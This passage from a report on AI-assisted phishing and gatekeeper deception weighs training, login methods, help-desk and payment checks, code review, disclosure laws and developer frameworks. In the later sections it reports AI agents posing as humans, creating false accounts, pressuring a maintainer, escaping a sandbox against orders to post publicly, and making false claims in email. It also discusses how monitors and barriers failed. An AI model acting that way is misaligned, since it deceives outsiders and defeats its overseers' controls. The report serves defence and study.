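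The reports were accurate enough to use. About 68% concerned malicious emails, or 79% counting spam. Software sorted most of them, leaving the IT department about 1.5 a day to handle in a company where 21,000 people had the reporting button. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and those who were told that their reports were correct reported more. In the last five months, 918 reports of real attacks led to the discovery of 252 campaigns comprising 28,830 emails.

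Reporting rates vary a lot between organizations. In *Phish Out of Water*, Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 16.8% reported the test phishing email and 7.2% clicked. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, 5.6% of emails led to a report and 12.5% to a click.

Training may increase reporting even where it hardly affects clicking. In *Does Phishing Training Work?*, an experiment with about 4,000 employees of a financial technology firm, Rozema and Davis (2025) found that people who did an interactive exercise reported phishing 37% more often than an untrained group. They call the effect modest, since it would turn ten reports into about 14. Their larger study of 12,511 employees, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025), reached a more pessimistic conclusion.

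Reporting protects colleagues best when they all receive the same message. AI can write a different email for each person, which makes the other copies harder to find by their wording, though a shared link or sender may still identify them. If only one payments clerk receives the message, there are no other recipients to protect, but a report can still warn the next person the deceiver tries. That matters against an agent that moves on after a refusal. A help desk would need an equally quick way to report calls.

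### Practice for conversations

Help-desk workers have to respond while the other person waits, so rehearsing a difficult request seems more relevant to them than a page of tips. In *The Effects of Group Discussion and Role-playing Training*, Chen, Sacré and colleagues (2024) tested group discussion and role-play with university staff. The experiment had 105 participants and a control group, according to a summary titled *The Effects of Group Discussion and Role-playing Anti-phishing Training*. Only role-play made people significantly more inclined than the control group to ask for support.

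An inclination to consult a colleague is useful at a help desk, because the worker doesn't have to judge the caller alone. But the experiment was small, concerned emails, and measured only what people intended to do. A company could test the idea on its own help desk by having someone make unannounced calls to workers who have rehearsed and workers who haven't, then counting how many in each group reset the password.

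### Which advice still works

The traditional advice to employees is to look for bad grammar and generic wording. These clues help only if they are more common in deceptive messages than in genuine ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of phishing emails and 5% of genuine emails contain obvious mistakes. A mistake then raises the odds of phishing tenfold, and clean text roughly halves them. If AI reduces the share of phishing emails with mistakes to 5%, the presence or absence of mistakes no longer helps employees identify phishing, so they have no reason to find clean text reassuring.

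Generic wording is also becoming less useful as a warning sign, because software can now find a person's employer and interests from an email address for a few cents. Accurate personal details are therefore no longer a reason to trust a message, although a mistake in them is still a good reason for suspicion.

Looking for urgency or a commanding tone doesn't seem to be a reliable way to spot phishing. Tóth and colleagues found that phishing emails with those features succeeded no more often than others. Emails did slightly better if they seemed to come from inside the company, contained personal information or appealed to people's helpfulness, but many genuine work emails have all of these features. In preliminary survey results from Walmart, Jacobs and colleagues also found no difference in clicking between the types of clue they tested.

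Advice about which requests to check is more reliable than advice about how to spot suspicious writing. A deceiver can change the tone, the story and the apparent sender, but still has to ask for what they want. Employees can learn a short list of requests that always need a separate check, such as a password reset, a login code or new bank details for a supplier. Like the participants who deflected the ViKing bot's requests, they don't have to work out whether the other person is lying.

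Employees should also report messages they are unsure about and their own mistakes. Of the people in the 15-month trial who did something dangerous, such as entering a password, and saw no training page, only 6% reported the email immediately. Each such report gives the security team a chance to change the password before anyone uses it. People are less likely to report mistakes if they expect to be punished, which is a reason not to penalize employees for failing a test.

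## Checks that hold when a person has been fooled

Some employees will fall for a deception however well an organization trains them, so it also needs checks that still work afterwards. The evidence for these checks varies a lot. For a few, someone has counted how many attacks succeeded and failed. Others have stopped the next step of an attack in a documented case where a person was fooled. The rest have only expert recommendations behind them, which may be sound but aren't based on such counts.

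| Check | Main cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Spare keys and setup | Measured effect |
| Recognized devices and limited access | Less freedom to use personal devices | Documented containment |
| Confirming a help-desk reset separately | Minutes to hours for a locked-out employee | Expert recommendation |
| Calling a supplier back before changing its bank details | Minutes to a day or more | Expert recommendation |
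| Two approvers and a payment delay | Hours to days | Expert recommendation |
| Independent review of outside code | Reviewers' time, often unpaid | Documented containment, partly by luck |

### Logins that an employee cannot give away

An employee who logs in with a password and a code can read both out to a caller. Phishing-resistant authentication leaves the employee nothing to read out, because it uses either a security key (a small device that plugs into a computer) or a passkey (which does the same job from a phone or laptop).

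When the employee registers, the device creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one and gives the website the public one. At each login the website sends a random number. The browser adds the address of the page it is showing, the device signs both with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. On a fake page the address is wrong, so even if the employee believes the caller, the device either finds no matching key or produces a signature that the real website rejects.

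Google has the best-known results. In *Mandatory keys cut successful phishing attacks on Google to zero*, Moon quotes a spokesperson who said the company had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" after it began requiring security keys, which more than 85,000 employees were using. But without a count from before the change, nobody can say how many takeovers the keys prevented.

Google's *New research* (2019) compares methods, using a year-long study of attacks on ordinary users' accounts. When a login looked suspicious, Google asked for further proof.

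| Proof requested | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Approval on the user's phone | 99% | 90% |

In Google's study, no user who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing. Google doesn't say how many such users there were, and people who choose to use keys may be more careful than others. But the way keys work is an independent reason to expect this result. The 90% figure for phone approvals may be too high today, because attackers now call employees and talk them through the approval.

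A more widely quoted kind of figure comes from Microsoft's *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), which found that requiring any second proof of identity cut the risk of compromise by 99.2%. That average covers every kind of attack, and most were presumably automated attempts to guess or reuse passwords. In Google's study, even a texted code stopped all attempts of that kind. The 99.2% is therefore weak evidence of how well a second proof protects against a caller who simply asks for the code.

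According to Yubico's *Google publishes two-year study on use of FIDO U2F Security Keys*, Google's employees logged in nearly two-thirds faster with a security key than with a texted code. Yubico also reports that Google saved enough on support to give everyone two keys and still cut its costs. Yubico makes security keys, so it has an interest in these results.

Many organizations still haven't switched to passkeys. Pogorelec (2026), in *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*, reports a survey by Yubico and Okta, a company that sells login software. In that survey, 43% of security professionals still logged in to work with passwords, although 87% knew about passkeys. Sataua (2026), in *‘The gap was not the awareness’*, reports another survey in which nearly one in four security professionals said that a second proof of identity was optional at their company.

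Handing out keys is not enough if employees can still log in another way. Okta's *Threat Intelligence* (2026), the company's security blog, describes a fake login page, first seen in August 2026, that tells employees their key may need to be registered again. The page then collects a code from them, which the criminals use to get in without defeating the key. Okta recommends setting the login system to refuse weaker methods.

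A key also proves only that the right employee logged in, so it doesn't stop a payments clerk who has logged in properly from paying a false invoice.

### What stopped the ReliaQuest intrusion

The security company ReliaQuest (2026) reports that someone phoned several of its employees, posing as a named member of its security team, and directed them to a fake login page. On August 22, 2026, one employee entered a password there and approved the criminal's login on their phone. The company then relied on a second line of defense.

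That let the caller into the company's identity dashboard, where employees open their work applications. The caller tried to open some of them but failed each time because ReliaQuest allows only its own devices to reach them. The company then ended the session, expired the password and reset all of the account's multi-factor authentication methods.

In one common kind of device check, the company installs a digital certificate on each computer it manages, and an application opens only if the computer can present one. The caller had obtained a password and an approval by phone, but could not get a company laptop that way. Health-ISAC's *ShinyHunters-Linked Social Engineering and Identity-Targeting Campaign*, a warning to healthcare organizations, concludes that confirming a person's identity is not enough without also checking the device.

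Security keys would probably have stopped the attack a step earlier, since the fake page could not have collected a usable login. Without the device check, the attack might have gone much further. Obsidian Security, which investigates such intrusions for its customers, reports that criminals in the same wave of attacks consistently took over one account, then moved through the connected applications and stole data. The comparison is informal, because Obsidian's customers may have differed from ReliaQuest in other ways.

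The account comes mainly from ReliaQuest, which sells security services and published it a day after the attack. Its review covered suspicious activity over only 48 hours. The extortion group ShinyHunters claimed a bigger success and posted screenshots. Muncaster (2026), in *ReliaQuest Rejects Compromise Claims After ShinyHunters Incident*, quotes SOCRadar, an outside security firm, which found that the group's posts did not demonstrate access to ReliaQuest's networks. The screenshots appear to show only the dashboard, which ReliaQuest admits the caller reached.

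The dates are less clear. Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack* (2026) places an exchange on X several days before the intrusion. In that exchange, the group replied to ReliaQuest with screenshots. If those screenshots showed the dashboard, the group got in earlier than ReliaQuest says. But Muncaster dates only ReliaQuest's post, to August 17, so the reply may have come later. Neither report describes any stolen customer data. The case is good evidence that a device check can contain a deceived employee's mistake, though this may not have been the group's only way in.

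Device checks prevent employees from simply working on a home computer. Mandiant suggests a compromise in which personal devices can view company data in a browser but not download it. The checks also offer no protection when the deceived employee does the damage on a company laptop, such as by making a fraudulent transfer.

Limiting what each account can do helps even when someone has been fooled. An employee who can't approve payments can't be talked into approving one, and an intruder who takes over the employee's account can't approve one either. Such limits are more important because an intruder may take over a network before the security team notices. Unit 42, a security research group, describes an intruder who went from first access to administrator of a company's whole network in under 40 minutes, using only built-in tools and pretexts.

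The same principle applies to help desks. If one team reset passwords and another reset second proofs of identity, a caller like the one in the Clorox case would have to deceive both. But a locked-out employee would wait longer, and the company would need more staff. The protection weakens if people keep permissions from old jobs, so someone has to review permissions regularly.

### Recovery as the weakest way in

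Every login system needs a way to readmit people who lose a phone or a key. Büttner and Gruschka (2024) found in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* that many Google and Apple users would lose access to their accounts if they lost a single device. In an experiment by Google, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when asked to use it. Companies therefore offer another way to log in, which usually requires less proof because the person has lost the usual proof.

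An attacker can choose the easiest way in. Suppose, using invented figures, that deceptive calls never get past a company's security keys but obtain a reset one time in five. The accounts are then as exposed as if there were no keys and one call in five succeeded.

In *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023), Amft, Krause and colleagues tested account recovery by creating accounts on 71 websites, setting up a second proof of identity and then acting as if they had lost it. They got back into 37 of the accounts, or 52%, and in most cases access to the account's email inbox was enough. They also reviewed the help pages of 1,303 websites. Of these, 179 accepted a hardware key for logging in, but none offered one for recovery. The study covered public websites, so the 52% is not an estimate for company help desks.

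Okta says criminals have adapted in the same way. Of six groups it describes, three targeted password recovery and three targeted enrollment, the step where an employee registers a new way of logging in. In one version, the caller starts a password reset during the call and persuades the employee to approve it.

Criminals have even used the move to passkeys as a pretext. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) describes callers who tell employees to register a passkey and send them to imitation Microsoft pages. While the employee completes steps that do nothing, the criminals can register a passkey of their own. Microsoft then sends a genuine email saying that someone has added a passkey. This email should expose the intrusion, but it supports the caller's story because the employee is expecting it. Okta had not directly observed this group taking over a Microsoft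 account.

AI agents can help attackers find weak account recovery procedures. In October 2026 Okta reported that attackers were using agents to test companies' registration, login and recovery pages, in some cases for more than 390 hours. These agents did not need to deceive anyone, but a criminal who knows which companies have weak reset procedures can use that information to choose which employees to call.

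The best remedy is to make account recovery as demanding as login. Okta recommends requiring employees to use an existing key or passkey before they can add or replace one, and having each employee register at least two devices. Someone who loses a laptop can then use their phone to register the replacement, without calling the help desk. Someone who loses all their devices still needs another way to recover the account, but this should be rare enough for the company to handle slowly and carefully.

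Okta, which sells software that enforces such rules, doesn't say how many attacks they have stopped. *The State of Passkeys Global Consumer and Workforce Report* (2026), from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, reports that 89% of organizations were confident they could restore access after someone lost a passkey. That figure doesn't show whether they could keep an impostor out. Microsoft will remove security questions, a weak method, from its password-reset feature in March 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

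### Confirming a reset at the help desk

When an employee does have to phone the help desk, Mandiant recommends the following steps:

1. The worker takes the request but changes nothing.
2. The worker calls the employee back on a number the company already holds.
3. The worker contacts the employee's manager separately and gets approval.
4. Only then does the worker reset the password or the second proof of identity.

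An employee number or a manager's name should not count as proof of identity, because criminals may already have both. This procedure would probably have stopped the Clorox caller. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) also recommends separate verification, in an alert about criminals who persuaded support staff to reset logins or register the criminals' devices. Neither organization gives figures on how many false requests these steps catch, so the support for them is expert recommendation.

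The call-back takes a few minutes, but the manager may be in a meeting or asleep in another time zone. A lost phone is a common reason for needing a reset, and an employee who has lost theirs can't take the call. The company needs an equally strict fallback for these employees, such as a visit to an office, or the fallback will be another weak way in.

The procedure can also fail if a criminal has changed the phone number on file or has phoned the manager first with a plausible story. Clorox's lawsuit alleges that workers simply skipped the check. Software could prevent that by blocking the reset until the manager approves it from their own account. Even a help-desk worker who believed the caller could not then make an exception.

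Employees need a similar check when someone calls claiming to be from the IT department. Mandiant advises ending the conversation and contacting a known support channel. At ReliaQuest, the caller used a real colleague's name, so calling that colleague's listed number would probably have exposed the deception.

### Whether live video still proves identity

Mandiant's strictest procedure adds a live video call in which the employee holds a government ID next to their face. The help-desk worker compares the face with the ID and checks the name against company records. Mandiant recommends this check, along with the manager's approval, as a temporary measure when risk is heightened.

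The Arup fraud showed that a familiar face on a video call can be fake, but the fake colleagues in that call hardly had to respond to anyone. A help-desk worker can ask the caller questions and tell them to move, which makes imitation harder. Mandiant gives no figures on how often workers detect fakes, though, and the software for making them is likely to improve faster than workers' ability to spot them.

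A help desk worker can hardly judge through a webcam whether an ID card is genuine, so comparing the caller's face with the company's own photograph of the employee is a better test. Okta suggests leaving rare cases to specialized services that check an ID and test whether a live person is in front of the camera. These services have better tools than a help desk, but they also have to keep up with better fakes.

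Live video alone is therefore no longer good proof of identity. It is still useful if the worker calls the employee using contact details already on file, because an impostor would then need control of the employee's phone or account as well as a convincing face. Most of the protection comes from the contact details. For an administrator whose account gives access to the whole network, an in-person identity check may be worth a day's delay.

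### Calling back before payment details change

A payments clerk who receives new bank details for a supplier should leave the old ones in place, call a known contact at the supplier, and ask whether the details have changed. The clerk should take the phone number from their own company's records, not from the email or invoice, because whoever wrote those could have supplied a false one.

Calling a supplier on a phone number already on file to confirm a request works even when criminals have hacked the supplier's real email account and sent the request from it, because they usually don't control the supplier's phone too. Mandiant similarly advises help desks that get a call from someone claiming to represent a software supplier to end the call and reach the supplier's account manager through contact information on file.

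A call-back takes a few minutes if the contact answers and perhaps a day or more if not. It fails if the clerk's records are already wrong, so a supplier's request to change its phone number needs as much care as a request to change its bank details. It also fails when a senior colleague, or someone impersonating one, persuades the clerk to skip it.

Some banks also automatically compare the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account and warn the payer if the two differ. This check takes seconds and doesn't depend on information from the person requesting the money. It catches a criminal who gives a supplier's name with somebody else's account number. It doesn't help if the criminal controls an account in a matching name or has given the payer a reason to expect a mismatch. A fall in fraud after a bank introduces the check would only suggest that the check works, since other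 defenses and criminals' methods change too. A comparison with similar customers who didn't yet have the check would be more convincing.

### Why two approvers are weaker than they look

Many companies require two people to approve a large payment. One enters it, and the other reviews it before the bank sends the money. The chance that a false request gets past both is

P(both approve) = P(first approves) × P(second approves, given that the first did).

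Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of two approvers, acting alone, would approve one false request in five. If they judge independently, both approve one in 25, or 4%. But if the second person sees only the first one's recommendation and accepts it nine times in ten, both approve 18%, only slightly fewer than the 20% one person would approve alone.

A deceiver can also contact both approvers. An AI agent can write to each with almost no extra work and keep the two stories consistent, so each approver may be reassured that the other has heard the same thing. Or the deceiver can invent the second person, as happened at Arup and in AISI's July 2026 test.

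A rule that a second person must approve payments is much stronger if the company chooses that person and the payment system sends them the request directly. The two people should also check different sources, so that either check can expose a false story. For example, one could call the supplier about the bank details while the other asks the relevant department whether it ordered the goods.

A delay before the first payment to a new account gives people time to discover a fraud. At Arup, a one-day hold would have helped only if the employee had contacted head office within that day, so the system should notify someone outside the original exchange as soon as the hold begins. Holds also make some genuine payments late, and companies will want an exception for emergencies. A deceiver will claim to have an emergency, so the exception needs its own call-back.

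Separating these duties is standard advice in accounting, and the reasoning is sound. But we lack a measurement of how often a second approver stops a payment after a deceiver has convinced the first.

### Reviewing code from outside

For a software project, the equivalent of a call-back is a review by someone the contributor did not bring in. A maintainer picks a reviewer who already has a record on the project and ignores endorsements from unfamiliar accounts. The reviewer reads the change and runs it in an isolated environment. Before a release, someone also rebuilds the package from the public source code and compares the result with the package being released. This comparison could have exposed the part of the XZ Utils backdoor that was only in the package.

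Mandiant recommends requiring at least two approvals and a cryptographic signature for changes to important code. A signature shows which key was used to sign the code, but not the signer's intentions. Jia Tan, who planted the xz Utils backdoor, could have signed every change with a genuine key. Requiring two approvals would have been a greater obstacle, unless Jia Tan controlled both approving accounts.

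The July 2026 test is the only documented case of containment, which happened because the student Sinan Can Demir ran Mythos 5's code instead of relying on the discussion about it. The case is weaker evidence for a review rule, because no rule had assigned Demir to run the code.

Many volunteer projects have only one active maintainer, so requiring a second reviewer could stop them from accepting any changes. Companies that depend on such a project could pay for reviewers and wait before installing new versions that fix nothing urgent. Freund found the xz Utils backdoor about a month after its release, so a company that waited six weeks would never have installed it. But waiting is risky when a new version fixes a security flaw, and it protects nobody unless someone else examines the code in the meantime.

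## Limits placed on the AI agents themselves

A call-back or a second approver can stop a deceptive request only after someone has received it. Operators, the people and organizations that run AI agents, can keep their agents from sending some of these requests. Developers and lawmakers can also help, though much of what they do works only if the operator is honest.

### What AISI changed after July 2026

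During a UK AISI test in July, an agent pressured a software maintainer. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests and said it would control agents' internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they run, and rethink how it designs them. In October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that all three changes were in place and that most testing could resume.

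Restricting agents' internet access more tightly is the change most likely to have prevented the contact. AISI had given agents internet access partly so that they could download tools, and an agent that can only download can't create an account, submit code or message anyone. But GitHub hosts many of these tools as well as the maintainer's project, so a rule that allows or blocks whole sites would either leave the maintainer within reach or cut off the tools. The rule has to treat downloading and posting differently.

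In July, AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm about three days after the behavior began, when the agent used an anonymity network to get past some of GitHub's restrictions. A live monitor built for the test could have reacted to the first false account. Blocking that step would have prevented the agent from contacting the maintainer, but if the monitor had only alerted staff, the agent could have sent a message before anyone read the alert and stopped the agent.

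Better test design would have been the least reliable protection. AISI now checks that each task is correctly specified and that agents can solve it in the intended way. These checks would have caught the faulty prompt, but agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with the correct instructions.

### Orders, barriers and approval

AISI's three changes don't include an order not to deceive people, although the institute listed the lack of one as one of the causes. Operators should give such an order, since a blunt one prevented most of the attacks in AISI's later replays. But it can't be the only protection. IST describes an internal OpenAI model that was explicitly told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but spent about an hour finding a flaw in its isolated environment so that it could open a public submission on GitHub.

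In that case, both an order and a technical barrier failed. IST also notes that before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, earlier models had hit the same obstacle and stopped trying. A barrier that stops one model may not stop the next, so operators need to test it again whenever they switch models.

Barriers can also be missing by mistake. In the incident with the software package, Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The package ran on 15 real systems. An operator can find such a mistake by trying to reach the internet from the agent's machine before the agent starts work.

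According to IST, the incidents of summer 2026 shared three conditions: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agent had some route to the internet. These conditions make such incidents possible but not likely, since AISI's test had all three and agents stayed within the test's scope in most runs. Still, an ordinary office agent that has an email account and runs unmonitored meets two of them.

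An operator can also require a person's approval before an agent contacts an outsider, as the AI Village's staff did in 2026. This suits an agent that seldom contacts outsiders, but if it writes hundreds of messages a day, the approver will probably stop reading them carefully.

The approver also has to be able to recognize a falsehood. A false identity is easy to spot because the approver knows whom the agent works for, but a false fact is harder to catch. When the Village's agents wrote in an email that a charity was deploying their tool around the world, nothing in the email showed that this was untrue. An approver would have needed to see the charity's reply next to the draft.

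### What platforms allow

GitHub's terms have long required a human to create each account. A person may set up a "machine account" for software, but remains responsible for what it does. After agents broke these terms in the July test, GitHub worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

The rule gave GitHub grounds to act afterwards, but it didn't stop Mythos 5 from opening false accounts. Stricter identity checks at sign-up would stop more agents, but they would also exclude some honest people, and an agent could still pay someone to pass them. Platforms should also be careful about suspending accounts just because they belong to an agent, since agents that hide being an AI would then last longer than those that admit it.

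### What developers measure

System cards would be a natural place to report how often a new model deceives outsiders, but the incidents METR collected from Anthropic's cards do not include a rate.

The most useful published rates, which varied widely between models, come from AISI's simulated tests of stuck agents. Developers could run the same kind of test before each release and publish the results, including how often the model suspected it was being tested.

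Google DeepMind (2026) measured manipulation by randomly assigning participants to a comparison group without AI or to a model that the researchers had steered either explicitly or less directly. The researchers recorded participants' attitudes before and after, and what they then did. They distinguish efficacy, meaning how well manipulation works, from propensity, meaning how often the model attempts it. A model with high efficacy and low propensity is dangerous mainly when a criminal directs it. The studies concern beliefs and behavior in general, so they don't show how often a gatekeeper would accept a pretext.

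### How far refusals and bans help

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and they ban accounts that they catch misusing the models. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* lists fraud and phishing among the risks the company considers when a model learns to operate a computer.

No developer appears to have published an estimate of how much fraud these measures prevent. Experiments suggest that determined people can get around them. The ViKing researchers reworded their instructions, and the Braunschweig emails came from open models, which people can run without an account that a company could ban. Switching between several companies' models, as the matplotlib agent's operator claimed to have done, also makes misuse harder to notice.

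Counting banned accounts wouldn't show whether bans prevent crime, because a banned user can open another account or switch to an open model. Refusals and bans probably do most to delay criminals who lack skill or need the strongest models.

A developer may also have less reason to strengthen its safeguards when others have weak ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to consider whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, in which case releasing its own would add little risk. This is reasonable for one company, but if every company does this, each can use the others' weak safeguards to justify its own.

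### Manipulation in the safety frameworks

A safety framework is a set of published rules a developer uses to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need extra protection. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably result in severe harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory and decides for itself whether a model has reached it. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), criticizes the framework for limited external accountability.

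OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion on a scale from low to critical, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The company removed persuasion when it announced *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), arguing that the category did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and found it entirely unconvincing. Fortune (2025) reported that other critics had also singled out the removal.

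Manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework defines tiers of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI prefers to monitor manipulation after release instead of testing for it beforehand. That makes sense for criminal campaigns, because a phishing email that can look innocent on its own looks suspicious when the same account sends a thousand. It makes less sense for unprompted deception, which AISI has measured in simulations.

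Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, none of them for manipulation. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one is for automated research. For misaligned AI, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong safety argument, which would probably include evidence that their models aren't inclined to deceive or manipulate users. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, a separate compliance framework from December 2025 does cover harmful manipulation and has a tiered system.

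Developers can use the *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is based on the code, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that a developer must always assess, and notes that the code does not prescribe risk tiers. Signatories set their own "clear and measurable thresholds" for each risk, according to a passage from the code reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

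| Framework | How it treats manipulation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (April 2026) | Separate risk | Yes, exploratory |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (since April 2025) | No longer a tracked risk | None |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Separate risk | None defined |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (July 2026) | Part of the case for safety of misaligned AI | None |
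| Anthropic, compliance framework (December 2025) | Separate risk | Tiered system |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | One of four main risks | Each company sets its own |

OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of how it follows the EU code, but the summary contains no measurable threshold for manipulation. A fuller unpublished version may have one. If not, it is hard to see how OpenAI meets that part of the code.

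Even a strict threshold would rarely apply to the deception of a gatekeeper, because these frameworks address very large-scale harm. OpenAI's examples of severe harm include a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses. The FBI's average loss for business email compromise is about $123,000 per complaint, so it would take roughly 8,000 cases to lose that much. OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation also centers on elections and public opinion, so it has little relevance to deceiving a payments clerk.

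An agent that lies on its own initiative fits better under loss of control. The behavior of the agent in AISI's test falls between OpenAI's two lowest tiers for that risk. The lowest tier describes a model that deceives in "narrow, highly prompted scenarios", but nobody had prompted this agent to deceive anyone. The next tier describes a model that can reliably evade detection, which this agent did not do.

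### Laws that require an AI to identify itself

The EU and several American states require some AI systems to disclose what they are.

| Law | In force since | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Providers must design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious |
| California's bot law | July 2019 | Nobody may use an undisclosed bot to deceive people online in order to promote a sale or influence a vote |
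| Utah's AI disclosure law | May 2024 | Businesses must disclose the use of generative AI when a consumer clearly asks |
| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | Businesses must tell consumers about a chatbot that could reasonably pass for a human |

The EU rule is the broadest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they explain how the Commission applies the rule to agents. By its first contact with a person, an agent should disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. A provider that can't predict whom its agent will contact should build the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. This includes people acting for a company, so the rule presumably covers contact with help-desk workers and payments clerks. An operator doesn't need to disclose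 AI-written text that a human has properly reviewed and sent as the main correspondent, but the possibility of human review isn't enough.

The name of the person behind an agent is more useful to a gatekeeper than the fact that the agent is an AI. A help-desk worker can call that person on a number already on file and ask whether they sent the agent.

The three state laws mainly protect consumers and voters. They would rarely apply to an agent that asks a help desk for a password or asks a maintainer to accept code, because such an agent is usually not selling anything or seeking votes.

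A duty to disclose that an agent is an AI works only on people who fear the penalty. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine under the EU rule at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which gives companies that sell agents a good reason to comply. A criminal who uses an agent for fraud already risks prison, so a fine for not disclosing the AI adds little deterrence. An agent may also lie even if its provider designed it to be open about being an AI, as Mythos 5 did when it posed as a human to GitHub. A regulator might penalize the provider later, but that wouldn't help the person the agent had already deceived.

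The EU also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read. Faegre Drinker gives December 2, 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market in August. An email filter could look for these marks, but a criminal running an open model can leave them out.

If all honest agents identify themselves, staff may start to assume that anyone who doesn't is human and can be trusted. Suppose, using invented figures and ignoring human fraudsters, that a help desk gets 1,000 requests: 900 from people, 90 from honest agents and 10 from agents posing as people. Once the honest agents identify themselves, 910 requests appear to come from people. About 99% of those do, compared with 90% of all requests. But the 10 deceptive requests remain, and their share rises slightly, from 1% of all requests to 1.1% of those that appear to come from people.

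## Estimating how exposed an organization is

An organization's exposure is the probability that at least one attempt to deceive its gatekeepers obtains what the deceiver wanted. For one attempt to succeed, the request has to arrive, the person has to believe it and act on it, and every later check has to miss it. The chance p that one attempt succeeds is therefore

p = P(arrives) × P(believed) × P(acted on) × P(not stopped),

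where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

If a deceiver makes n attempts and the outcome of one doesn't affect the others, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At least one succeeds in all other cases, so

exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Exposure is roughly n × p when n × p is well below 1, so halving p halves it. When n × p is large, exposure is close to 100%, and even a big reduction in p may barely lower it.

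### Twenty recipients

If an attacker emails 20 employees, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.961^20, or 55%, at the 3.9% click rate for generic emails in the Braunschweig experiment. The chance rises to 88% at the 10% rate for emails tailored by AI, and to over 99% at the 24.2% rate for emails tailored by hand.

Czybik and colleagues calculate the 3.9% from emails delivered and the 10% from emails sent. Using emails sent for both lowers the 55% to 49% and leaves the 88% unchanged, so the difference hardly matters here.

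To compare defenses, we assume for now that every click gives the attacker access unless a later check stops it. The table starts from a 10% click rate and changes one thing at a time.

| Defense | Success rate per email (p) | Exposure with 20 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 88% |
| Training as effective as in San Diego | 9.1% | 85% |
| Training that halves clicks | 5% | 64% |
| A warning on the email that cuts clicks by 64% | 3.6% | 52% |
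| A later check that stops 76% | 2.4% | 38% |
| A later check that stops 90% | 1% | 18% |
| A later check that stops 95% | 0.5% | 10% |

The San Diego row uses the statistical model of Ho and colleagues, in which training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5%. Halving the click rate, a much larger reduction, would still leave exposure at 64%. A check that stops 95% of the people who click lowers exposure to about 10%.

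The check does more than training because it stops a larger share of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, not because it comes later. A check that stopped only half of them would have the same effect as training that halved clicks. In Google's study, texted codes stopped 76% of targeted attacks and phone approvals stopped 90%. The 95% is an assumption, and nobody has measured what share a call-back or a second approver stops.

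Training reduces exposure by a larger proportion once a good check is in place. If the check stops 95% and training also halves clicks, exposure falls from about 10% to 5%.

Twenty recipients is a small campaign. Even with the 95% check, exposure rises to 63% with 200 recipients and 99% with 1,000. To keep exposure at 10% with 1,000 recipients, the check would have to stop about 99.9% of those who click. Few procedures that depend on human judgment are likely to be that reliable, which is a strong argument for logins that employees cannot give away.

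The 95% check raises the number of emails an attacker needs for a better-than-even chance of success from seven to 139. At $0.03 each, 139 emails cost about $4, so the attack is still cheap.

### From a click to a compromise

Many people who click a phishing link give nothing away. In the study of real phishing sites mentioned earlier, at least 7.4% of visitors gave up their credentials. The share was much higher in the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues. Among employees who saw no training page, there were about 70 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, for every 100 clicks.

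With a 10% click rate, 20 recipients and no later check, exposure is 14% with the first share and 77% with the second. The range widens if the click rate also varies.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 3.9% | 24.2% |
| Share of clickers who give something away | 7.4% | 70% |
| Exposure with no later check | 6% | 98% |
| Exposure with a check that stops 95% | 0.3% | 16% |

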